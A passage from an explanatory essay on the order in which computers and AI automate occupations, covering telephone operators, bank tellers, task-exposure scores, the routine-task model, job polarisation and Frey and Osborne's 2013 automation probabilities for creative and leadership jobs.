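# The order in which AI automates jobs, and whether creative work and leadership come last

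## What it means for one job to be automated before another

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. In most forecasts, some occupations are automated first, others later, and a few perhaps never. Economists, engineers and computer scientists have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and the predicted order has changed several times.

A long-standing claim is that routine work will be automated first, meaning work that follows rules explicit enough to write as a program. Many forecasters add that creative work, which people value for new ideas, text, images, music or designs, will be automated late. Leading people is expected to be automated later still, and top leadership, meaning the chief executive, senior executives and board who set an organisation's aims, last. A rival claim is that skilled physical work, such as an electrician's, will be automated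 last. It is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for computers, while things people find easy can be hard for computers.

Testing a claim that AI will automate one job before another requires choosing which of three events to compare, since they can be decades apart. Automation becomes feasible when a machine can do the work as well as a person and more cheaply, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption happens when employers use the machine. The employment effect is the resulting change in how many people employers hire, keep or pay in the occupation.

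### Telephone operators, 1889 to 1984

Early telephone users could not dial. They asked an operator, almost always a young woman, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889, and La Porte, Indiana, had an automatic exchange by 1892 (Price, 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*). AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, tested such equipment for years and found it no better than its operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, conclude from the company's archives that machines matched operators on speed and errors by about 1917. AT&T's engineers expected at the time to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

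Adoption took another six decades. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched over in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to the other parts of the telephone system that depended on operators. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. Subscribers' numbers also began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until engineers assigned letters to the digits. Even after AT&T solved these problems, the machines paid for themselves only in larger exchanges, so small towns switched later.

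Meanwhile, the number of operators grew from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 around mid-century, then fell to under 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984, according to Price. The national count kept rising for some three decades after AT&T began to automate because demand for calls grew so much. Someone ranking occupations in 1930 could have put operators near the front by feasibility, somewhere in the middle by adoption, and near the back by jobs lost.

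The national count also doesn't show what happened in each city. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities before and after the switch to dial telephones, and found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. Employment among young women as a whole held up, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew. But women who were already operators were more likely, ten years later, to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

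Forecasts of when machines would replace telephone operators were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Around 1940, congressional hearings raised the prospect of complete mechanisation within a few years. The forecast was right about the machine, but adoption took nearly four decades longer. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline in operator jobs might be almost over, because no machine in sight could handle credit card, directory and conference calls. The next year, the Bell System, AT&T's network of operating companies, installed its first permanent fully electronic exchange.

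### Tasks and exposure

Most modern forecasts start with tasks rather than occupations. A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a contract clause or settling a dispute between two employees, and an occupation is the set of tasks that one person is employed to do. Forecasters who score only tasks still have to decide how to combine those scores for a whole occupation, and that choice greatly affects the dates they predict.

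For the United States, the list of tasks nearly always comes from O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. Version 30.3, from 2026, has 18,796 task statements. The department updates the database piecemeal, and the next release, 31.0, brought new data for 208 of roughly 1,000 occupations.

The usual score built on this list is exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the definition that many later rankings borrow. A task counts as exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. Human raters and the model GPT-4 applied that test to O\*NET's tasks. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed,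 and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

Under this definition, a person still does the work, but faster. Exposure is therefore a rough guide to technical feasibility and doesn't measure job loss. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation. The scores also depend on which other tools raters assume are available alongside the model. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language and code abilities of the time, but the share rose to as much as 49% when raters allowed for other generative models and added software.

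A list of tasks is also limited to what someone could write down. It can miss tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain from experience but cannot fully put into words, such as how hard to press a chisel or when a polite client is about to leave. Programmers could not turn this knowledge into rules, so for a long time it limited what computers could do. Systems that learn from examples don't need those rules, but much skilled work leaves no record for them to learn from.

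A simple lack of context causes similar problems and is easier to fix. A writer at the research group Epoch AI went through a year of received emails and asked why AI had not handled them. The AI lacked information such as whether the recipient wanted the job on offer, or what two colleagues had agreed in conversation. Writing the text was rarely the obstacle.

### Why losing tasks can add jobs

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10% and get far more done. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that the same change might leave less work and fewer people doing it. The outcome depends first on how much more customers buy when the price falls. In an example from Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, ten workers each make one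 calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. The firm needs only one worker if buyers want no more calculators than before, but it hires more if the lower price raises sales to more than ten times their earlier level.

Most bank teller jobs in the United States survived the spread of cash machines, but the number of tellers fell after people began to bank on their phones. Cash machines helped cut the average urban branch from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, a fall of 35%, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas, according to the IMF (2015). Together, these changes imply that the number of urban tellers fell by only about 7%. Over a longer period, the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted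 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035, partly because fewer customers visit a branch.

David Oks, an economist and essayist quoted in Fortune (2026), concludes from this that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" is what displaces workers. The cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks, while the smartphone removed the reason to go to the bank. His conclusion fits tellers well but is too strong as a general rule, because dial switching automated the telephone operator's central task within the same network, and most operators' jobs disappeared in the cities that adopted it.

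The effect of automation on an occupation also depends on which tasks are automated. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) follows two American occupations from 1980 to 2018, both full of routine work and alike on an exposure score. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson suggest that computers took over the easy part of bookkeeping and left the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. In the stockroom, they suggest, computers took over the part that needed training and left work that almost anyone could do. They concede that the number of bookkeepers may have fallen because demand for bookkeeping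 was already met.

### A job with ten tasks

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person an hour, and the result is worthless unless all ten are done correctly. AI now does eight of them and gets each right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all eight right with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About a third of the results contain a mistake, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the person who does the last two tasks also has to check the other eight. If each check takes a quarter of an hour, checking takes two hours. Redoing failed tasks adds 0.4 hours on average, and the person's own two tasks take another two hours, so the job takes 4.4 hours instead of ten.

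If reliability rises to 99.5% per task, all eight tasks succeed 96% of the time. An employer who accepts 4% faulty results can then stop checking, and the job takes two hours.

| What AI does | Chance that all AI tasks succeed | Human hours per job | Growth in demand that would keep staffing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 | – |
| Eight tasks at 95% | 66% | 4.4 | 2.3 times |
| Eight tasks at 99.5% | 96% | 2 | 5 times |
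| Ten tasks at 99.5% | 95% | 0 | No amount is enough |

When AI takes over the last two of the job's ten tasks, the results get very slightly worse, because AI can now make mistakes in ten tasks instead of eight, but employment changes completely. As long as at least one task needs a person, enough new demand can keep everyone employed. Once no task needs a person, extra demand creates no work for people. An exposure score would show only a modest rise, from 80% to 100%.

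Automating a task costs money, and Imas points out that employers get the best return when it removes the last reason to employ someone. A job with few tasks is therefore at greater risk than its exposure suggests. Imas contrasts long-haul truck driving, which is mostly one task, with management consulting, which combines seven or eight.

The table assumes that workers use freed time to complete more jobs, but they could instead do the two remaining tasks better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyzes that case, following a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which the qualities of all the steps multiply. Suppose a worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. Machines take *k* tasks, and the worker spreads the same hours over the rest. Output rises if the machines' quality, as a fraction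 of the worker's earlier quality, exceeds ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*). If machines take eight tasks out of ten, they need only about 67% of the worker's earlier quality to raise output, and probably the worker's pay. This assumes, generously, that five times the attention makes a task five times as good. If extra care soon stops helping, the machines' quality has to be higher than 67%.

AI systems are much less reliable on longer tasks. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the best models succeeded half of the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour. They reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Epoch AI extrapolated that a 99% success rate would require tasks of under a minute, but warned that there was little data for success rates that high.

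Those task lengths have since grown a great deal. As of December 2026, agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many-step jobs on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) predicted that agents would complete tasks of about this length half the time by the end of the year.

So far, doing a job's listed tasks well has not meant being able to do the job. Epoch AI noted that by February 2026 models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks, but the economic effects were still muted. Part of the reason is that people stay in an occupation to do the tasks machines cannot yet do, and this bottleneck moves as machines take over other tasks. If AI writes better questions for a podcast interview than the host does, the host's value shifts to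 asking the follow-up question that nobody could prepare. It is hard to know such tasks exist until the others have been automated, and this is a reason to distrust any forecast that reduces an occupation to one activity and then predicts when a machine will be able to do it.

People may lose a task they still do better than AI, which matters for anyone who expects creative work and leadership to last. That expectation assumes the final two tasks left to people will be ones like judging which idea is good or answering for a decision. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI takes over unbroken runs. A step in the middle of a run can go to AI even if a person would do it better, because automating the whole run is cheaper. Existing patterns of use fit the model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it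 also carries out the steps on either side. On this account, two human tasks at the end of the ten are safer than the same two in the middle.

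## 1958 to 2003: early forecasts and the rule that routine work goes first

In 1958 two American professors of management, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, published a forecast, "Management in the 1980's", in the Harvard Business Review. They expected computers to change middle management most. Industrial engineers had earlier taken the planning of factory work away from hourly workers, and Leavitt and Whisler thought analysts with computers would do the same to many middle managers. Some middle-management jobs would follow set procedures and lose status and pay, while others would move up into top management. Large companies would centralise, and top managers would spend more time on planning and innovation. Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, later summed up the forecast more harshly, as the demise of middle management.

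In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, forecast the feasibility of automation separately from its adoption. Langlois (2002) discusses the essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years", and that they would probably match the brain's problem-solving within ten. He expected eyes, hands and legs to be harder to replace.

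To predict how computers would be used, Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. Suppose computers make investment decisions a hundred times faster than executives, and equally well, but handle employees' grievances only ten times faster. A company should then give the investment decisions to computers and the grievances to executives, even though computers are faster at both. This holds only if computers are so scarce that using one for grievances means taking it off investments. The argument also doesn't establish what the executives would earn.

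Simon expected people in 1985 to work in maintenance, in personal service, in hand-and-eye jobs that were not worth automating, and in designing products and organisations, which included top management. Bosses would remain, but they would supervise less and spend more time on non-routine problems. Another essay from the same year, *The New Science of Management Decision*, divided decisions into programmed ones, which recur often enough to have a set procedure, and non-programmed ones, which are new and call for judgment. Simon thought computers would eventually make both kinds.

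Leavitt (1963), in *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, predicted that within 10 or 15 years managers would have to become "eggheads", relying more on analysis and less on experience. They would make bigger decisions and find out sooner if they were wrong. Because analytic methods improve quickly, managers would also become outdated during their careers.

### What had happened by the 1980s

Early computers mostly did clerical work. *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965) cites a 1965 survey of large American companies in which 99% reported using computers for accounting and 74% for inventory control, but only 33% for business forecasting.

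Some companies changed in the way Leavitt and Whisler expected. Myers describes a manufacturer that moved control of spare parts from 25 depots to a computer at its divisional office. It abolished 25 supervisory posts in the depots and created three at the divisional office. Together with a change in accounting, this cut field staff by 460 and added 210 people at the centre. But a second study, of eight companies, found no clear trend towards centralised decision-making. At one bank, investment decisions no longer needed a senior official's review, because the computer gave junior staff the figures they needed.

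Leavitt soon conceded that the change was slow. In 1966, Klahr and Leavitt wrote in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that computers had affected many routine lower-level jobs but had hardly touched top managers' jobs, and that middle line managers "have not been swept away". Their explanation was that new problems tend to reach an organisation at the top, in a form so vague that finding the problem can be harder than solving it. Top managers define the problem and pass it down, and staff below turn it into a procedure. A computer can then replace the people who carry out the procedure, but by then the top managers have moved on to something else. Klahr and Leavitt still expected heuristic programs, which narrow a problem down by making good but fallible guesses, to reach upper management later.

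By the time the original forecast was due to come true, the evidence on middle managers was mixed. Crowston and Malone wrote in 1987 that many of the early predictions had not come true. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites an estimate that information technology had eliminated almost a third of American middle managers, but also describes an "empirical paradox" over whether the technology raises or lowers their number. Companies were also cutting management for other reasons in those years, so even an accurate count of the lost jobs would not show how many were lost to computers.

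Simon's forecast of what machines would be able to do was much too early. In 2002 Langlois thought machines were still far from matching human perception and movement, and that it was debatable whether they had matched human problem-solving. But he concluded that Simon's forecast of how companies would use machines had held up "remarkably well". Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell had already made the underlying point in *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 paper for the research organisation RAND. They argued that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between person and machine depends less on feasibility and more on the economic consequences.

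### Why the easy things are hard

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation of why eyes and hands would be difficult to replace, now called Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but found it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

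Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and avoiding danger for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large, efficient parts of the brain for this. These parts work without conscious effort, so people don't notice how much computation they do. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. It feels hard because the brain has little machinery for it, a limitation computers don't have.

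Moravec's explanation uses the age of a human ability to predict how hard it is to automate, which is only a rough guide. Management draws on both old and recent abilities, so the explanation doesn't put it as a whole at either end of the order. Working out a budget is a recent ability, while sensing that a colleague is angry is a very old one, so on Moravec's reasoning a machine should be able to do the first long before the second. Forecasters since 2023 have used a modern version of the argument to predict that office and research work will be automated before manual trades.

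Simon pointed out that a designer can either make a machine flexible enough for its surroundings or simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Langlois gives the example of crossing the American continent. Early explorers walked and climbed over rough ground, but railway companies laid tracks so that locomotives didn't have to deal with it. An assembly line also simplifies a machine's surroundings, so machines could take over much factory work decades before they could tidy a house.

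### The routine-task model

Moravec's argument concerns abilities, but to test a rule about jobs, economists needed something they could measure in many occupations over many years. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane divided tasks into routine ones, which computers could take over, and non-routine ones, which rest on tacit knowledge. They also separated manual from cognitive work, and divided non-routine cognitive work into analysis and interaction with other people.

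| Kind of task | Example | Expected effect of computers | Change in the US, 1970 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Bookkeeping | Replace people | Down 8.7 points |
| Routine manual | Placing a windscreen on an assembly line | Replace people | Down 4.3 points |
| Non-routine analytic | Solving a new problem | Make people more productive | Up 6.8 points |
| Non-routine interactive | Managing others | Make people more productive | Up 11.5 points |
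| Non-routine manual | Driving through city traffic | Little either way | Down, as in the 1960s |

In their model, an economy's output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computers, L_N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of non-routine work in production. Routine labour and computers are added together because either can do the same work. Non-routine labour stands outside the bracket because computers cannot replace it, but each person doing it produces more when there is plenty of routine work to build on. A lawyer with a thorough search of past cases, for example, can write a better argument.

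Since a computer can do whatever a routine worker does, no employer will pay the worker more than the computer costs. If the price of computing halves, routine pay halves. Employers also buy many more computers, so L_R + C, the total of routine labour and computing, grows. The marginal product of non-routine labour (L_N), meaning the extra output from one more unit of it, is β × ((L_R + C)/L_N)^(1−β). With β = 0.5, this is proportional to the square root of (L_R + C)/L_N. If L_R + C quadruples and L_N stays the same, the marginal product of non-routine labour doubles, and so does its pay.

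With β = 0.5, halving the price of computers leads employers to use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labour. Routine pay halves and non-routine pay doubles, so the ratio of non-routine to routine pay grows fourfold.

Workers can respond by changing jobs. For example, a worker might be able to do either three units of routine work a day or one unit of non-routine work. If each unit pays $100, the worker can earn $300 a day from routine work or $100 from non-routine work. After the price of computers halves, routine work pays the worker $150 a day and non-routine work pays $200. The worker switches to non-routine work but still earns a third less than before. Total pay for non-routine work can therefore rise even though many of the people who move into it earn less than they used to.

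The model also resolves the question Simon left open. Comparative advantage may keep people in work that computers could do, but their pay for it falls with the price of computing if computers are a perfect substitute. Autor and colleagues did not need to assume perfect substitution, only that computers replace routine labour more easily than non-routine labour.

### The evidence from 1960 to 1998

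For the test, Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O\*NET. Labor Department examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists chose one characteristic for each of the five kinds of task, combined the ratings with census and survey data on who held which jobs, and ranked jobs against the 1960 distribution. The points in the table are percentiles of that ranking. They mostly reflect people moving between occupations, since the ratings date from 1977.

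The timing fits the theory, since routine work was still growing in the 1960s and shrank once companies began to buy computers in quantity. Across 140 industries, those that relied most on routine tasks in 1960 tended to adopt computers most. An industry whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked, on average, 19 percentile points higher in computer use in 1997. But the 1960 share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries, so adoption depended largely on other factors.

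Industries that adopted computers faster also moved faster from routine to non-routine work from the 1970s through the 1990s, but not in the 1960s. The 1960s result makes it less likely that these industries would have changed anyway. The shift also occurred among workers with the same level of education, and within occupations. A government handbook of 1976 described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000, it described many of them as training new staff and doing research online.

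Autor and colleagues estimated that these changes in tasks could explain about 60% of the growth in demand for college-educated workers, relative to others, from 1970 to 1998. They called the calculation illustrative. It treats computers as the cause of changes in work, but employers choose their computers and their staff at the same time.

The results also depended on which ratings the economists used. When they substituted broader measures, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. The broader measure of interactive work also rose with computer use in the 1960s, too early for computers to be the likely cause.

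### The shrinking middle

The model barely covers non-routine manual work, such as cleaning, caring for patients or serving food. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning addressed this gap in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2007), a study of Britain from 1975 to 1999. They noted that routine jobs are mostly in the middle of the pay scale, in offices and factories. Non-routine jobs are at both ends, with managers and professionals at the top and cleaners and care workers at the bottom. If computers take routine work, the middle should shrink while both ends grow. Goos and Manning found this pattern, which economists call job polarisation.

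In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs made up 60% of employment in 1979 and 46% in 2012, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons found the same pattern in 16 Western European countries, where the share of middle-paid occupations fell by about nine percentage points between 1993 and 2010. They found that technology contributed more to the decline than the movement of work abroad did.

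High-skill employment grew less steadily than the rule implied. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that American demand for highly educated workers weakened after about 2000. Many graduates took less skilled jobs, pushing less educated workers further down the job ladder.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming found that demand had held up better for work with other people. He used O\*NET ratings to follow American occupations from 1980 to 2012. Jobs that need a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the workforce, while jobs that need much mathematics but little interaction, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew especially strongly in jobs that need both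 mathematics and social interaction.

Deming then compared two groups of young Americans, using surveys that asked about their sociability and tested their cognitive ability. Social skills raised pay and the chance of full-time work much more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. Deming argues that specialists in a team have to trade tasks, and that social skills make this easier. The argument applies to teamwork in general, so it covers nurses as much as chief executives. It also gives Simon's executive, left to handle grievances, some advantage over Leavitt's egghead, though the best-paid jobs increasingly needed both social and cognitive skills.

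### Why managers and creative professionals looked safe

By the early 2000s, direct evidence supported the case that management would be automated late. Computers had been in offices for four decades without displacing top managers. Autor and colleagues rated interactive work by how much a job involves directing, controlling and planning, and this kind of work had grown more than any other they tracked. Their rating is weaker evidence about individual managers, because it covers activities in many occupations and does not count the people in management posts.

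There was much less evidence that creative work would be hard to automate. Autor and colleagues listed creativity among the abilities that computers lacked, but none of their five ratings measured it. They measured analytic work by the level of mathematics a job requires, which has almost nothing to do with the work of a novelist or an illustrator. Creative professionals looked safe mainly because nobody could write the rules for a good story or picture.

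That reasoning depends on how people programmed computers at the time. Autor and colleagues wrote that creative and other non-routine cognitive tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers, and that the need for explicit instructions "at present" appeared to be the constraint. They noted in passing that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, were under development but had played little part in the changes they studied.

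*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) gave reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as an example of a non-routine task. Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and colleagues had already described a system for reading cheques in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), and banks were using it on several million cheques a day. The engineers had trained a neural network on many examples of handwritten characters, each labelled with the right answer, instead of writing rules.

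A system trained this way needs many examples and a way to tell good results from bad ones. There are huge numbers of stories, pictures and computer programs to learn from, although judging a story is harder than checking a digit. Records of managers calming disputes are much scarcer. The old division between routine and non-routine work classed all of these tasks as non-routine, so it could not show which of them machines would learn first. Two Oxford researchers changed the model in 2013 to allow for machine learning, but still expected creative and social work to be automated near the end.

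## 2013 to 2023: forecasts that put creative work and management near the end

Two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, published *The Future of Employment* in 2013. The paper ranked 702 American occupations by the probability that computers could take them over completely. It listed the probability for each one, so anyone could look up how much safer a composer was than a truck driver. Its estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk became one of the most quoted figures in the debate about automation.

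### Three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne kept the equation that Autor and colleagues had used, in which computers can replace some labour and make the rest more productive, but they changed which labour counts as replaceable. They still included routine work, and they added any non-routine work for which engineers could collect enough data to measure a program's success and improve it. For example, engineers can score a translation program against United Nations documents that human experts have already translated into six languages.

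Driving seemed to show that computers could do more than some economists had expected. In 2004 Levy and Murnane, two of the three economists behind the routine-task model, found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Google announced its self-driving cars six years later. Frey and Osborne concluded that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks.

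One bottleneck is perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble recognising objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular ones and recovering after dropping something. Employers can sometimes get round this by changing the surroundings, as Simon had pointed out. Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012, stuck bar codes on the floor so that its robots knew where they were, but most homes are too untidy for this to work.

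Creative intelligence is another. Frey and Osborne used the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. They thought novelty was fairly easy. A program called AARON had made thousands of line drawings, some of which were shown in galleries, and David Cope's EMI software composed music in the styles of particular composers. They thought value was harder because a programmer would have to state what makes a joke subtle or a painting good clearly enough to code it, and people disagree about such things across cultures and periods. Frey and Osborne therefore thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades".

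The last bottleneck is social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. Computers were poor at recognising emotions in real time and worse at responding to them. They did badly even in writing. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest held since 1990, judges chatted by text with a person and a program and tried to tell which was which. Even sophisticated programs failed to convince them. Frey and Osborne blamed the programs' lack of common sense, much of which is tacit knowledge.

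Their reasoning about creativity is hard to reconcile with their reasoning about data. Programs had learned to read handwriting from labelled examples, and people leave plenty of evidence of what they value in pictures and prose when they publish, buy, rate and caption them. A system can learn from that evidence without anyone deciding what beauty is, and commercial image generators were doing so by 2022.

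The evidence about conversation is also out of date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character. Managing staff involves much more than passing as human for five minutes.

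### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

To turn the bottlenecks into numbers, Frey and Osborne picked nine ratings from O\*NET.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

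Most of these ratings describe the level of ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, O\*NET's example of a low level is screwing in a light bulb. Packing oranges quickly is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is near the top.

Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. They read O\*NET's task lists and asked whether the best equipment then available could do every task in the job, given enough data. They gave the occupation a 1 if it could and a 0 if it couldn't. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

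A program called a Gaussian process classifier extended the labels to all 702 occupations. It gives each occupation a score, *f*, according to how closely its nine ratings resemble those of the labelled occupations, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about −4.2 gives 0.015, the figure for chief executives. The method allows for combinations of ratings, so one can matter only when another is high. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, its score stays near zero and its probability near 0.5. A middling probability can therefore mean that a job is moderately automatable, or just that the classifier had little relevant data. Computer programmers got 0.48, which on its own could mean either.

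| Occupation | Probability | Label given by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 0.0055 | – |
| Chief executives | 0.015 | Not automatable |
| Music directors and composers | 0.015 | – |
| Fashion designers | 0.021 | Not automatable |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | – |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 | – |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | – |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | – |
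| Computer programmers | 0.48 | – |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | – |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | – |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | – |

Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline" with two waves. Occupations above 0.7, which held 47% of American workers, would be automated first, perhaps within a decade or two. These were mostly jobs in transport, offices and factories, along with many in sales, construction and services. Automation would then slow down, gradually reaching occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, with 19% of workers, as robots became more dexterous. The remaining 33% of workers, including most managers, scientists and artists, would be safe until engineers solved creative and social intelligence.

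Leadership comes near, but not at, the end of this order. Recreational therapists have the lowest probability of automation, at 0.0028. First-line supervisors of mechanics are second, at 0.003, and chief executives are 70th. The differences in probability among these jobs are so small that they mean little, but they don't support the idea that leaders get safer with each promotion. Not every management job looks safe, since compensation and benefits managers got 0.96. Creative jobs vary just as widely, with choreographers at 0.004, actors at 0.37 and technical writers at 0.89.

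The forecast covers only whether jobs could feasibly be automated. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and that wages, regulation and public resistance would affect the pace. They also left out the case in which computers take over some of a job's tasks and the worker spends more time on the others.

### What the probabilities measure

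Chief executives and fashion designers were among the 70 occupations labelled by hand, and both got a 0, meaning not automatable. Their place near the end of the order therefore comes partly from Frey and Osborne's own labels. The classifier's result sometimes differed from the label. The group thought waiters were not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. It gave surveyors 0.38, although the group had called them automatable. For chief executives the result matched the label, which means only that their ratings look like those of other jobs the group considered safe.

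The accuracy score has the same limitation, because it measures agreement with the group's own labels. Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the 70 occupations, tested it on the other half and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894, which means that, given one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked them in the order the labels implied about 89% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. If the group was wrong about creative work, a classifier that reproduced the mistake would score just as well. Frey and Osborne could not test the classifier against jobs that had actually been automated, because most of the technology was not yet in wide use.

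The results also suggest that one of the three bottlenecks did hardly any work. On average, low-risk occupations scored 51 for originality and high-risk ones 32, as the theory implies. For manual dexterity the averages were 22 and 36, so the jobs at high risk needed *more* skill with the hands. The likely reason is that many manual jobs have low ratings for originality and social skill, and the classifier gave these more weight. Carpenters got 0.72, roofers 0.90 and restaurant cooks 0.96, even though Frey and Osborne had just explained why robots struggle with irregular objects in cluttered places. (Electricians, at 0.15, were an exception.)

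The nine ratings also leave out something more basic, which is how much data exists for each task. In Frey and Osborne's theory, engineers can automate a task once they have enough examples of it, but the ratings describe only what a person needs to do the job. Frey and Osborne predicted in their text that algorithms would learn to write software from large databases of code and would probably surpass human programmers eventually, but their ranking gave developers of software applications 0.042, the same as illustrators, because the job calls for originality.

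Other researchers objected to treating occupations as indivisible. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey in which workers in 21 countries reported what they did at work. People with the same job title did quite different things, and many in occupations rated as high risk spent time working with other people. Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across the countries. This is far below Frey and Osborne's 47%, but it does less to change the predicted order of automation. Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to work out which tasks make a job automatable, so their estimate still assumes that creative and social tasks protect people.

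In *Four Fundamentals of Workplace Automation* (2015), the consulting firm McKinsey assessed individual work activities and got a different order from Frey and Osborne, who had given landscaping workers a 0.95 probability of automation and chief executives 0.015. McKinsey estimated that existing technology could take over activities that fill more than 20% of a chief executive's working time, such as reading status reports and analysing data for decisions, but only a very small share of the work of landscapers and home health aides.

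The two results are compatible in principle, because automating a fifth of a chief executive's work would not eliminate the job. McKinsey's analysts thought the technology of the time could automate every activity in fewer than 5% of occupations.

### The ranking after 13 years

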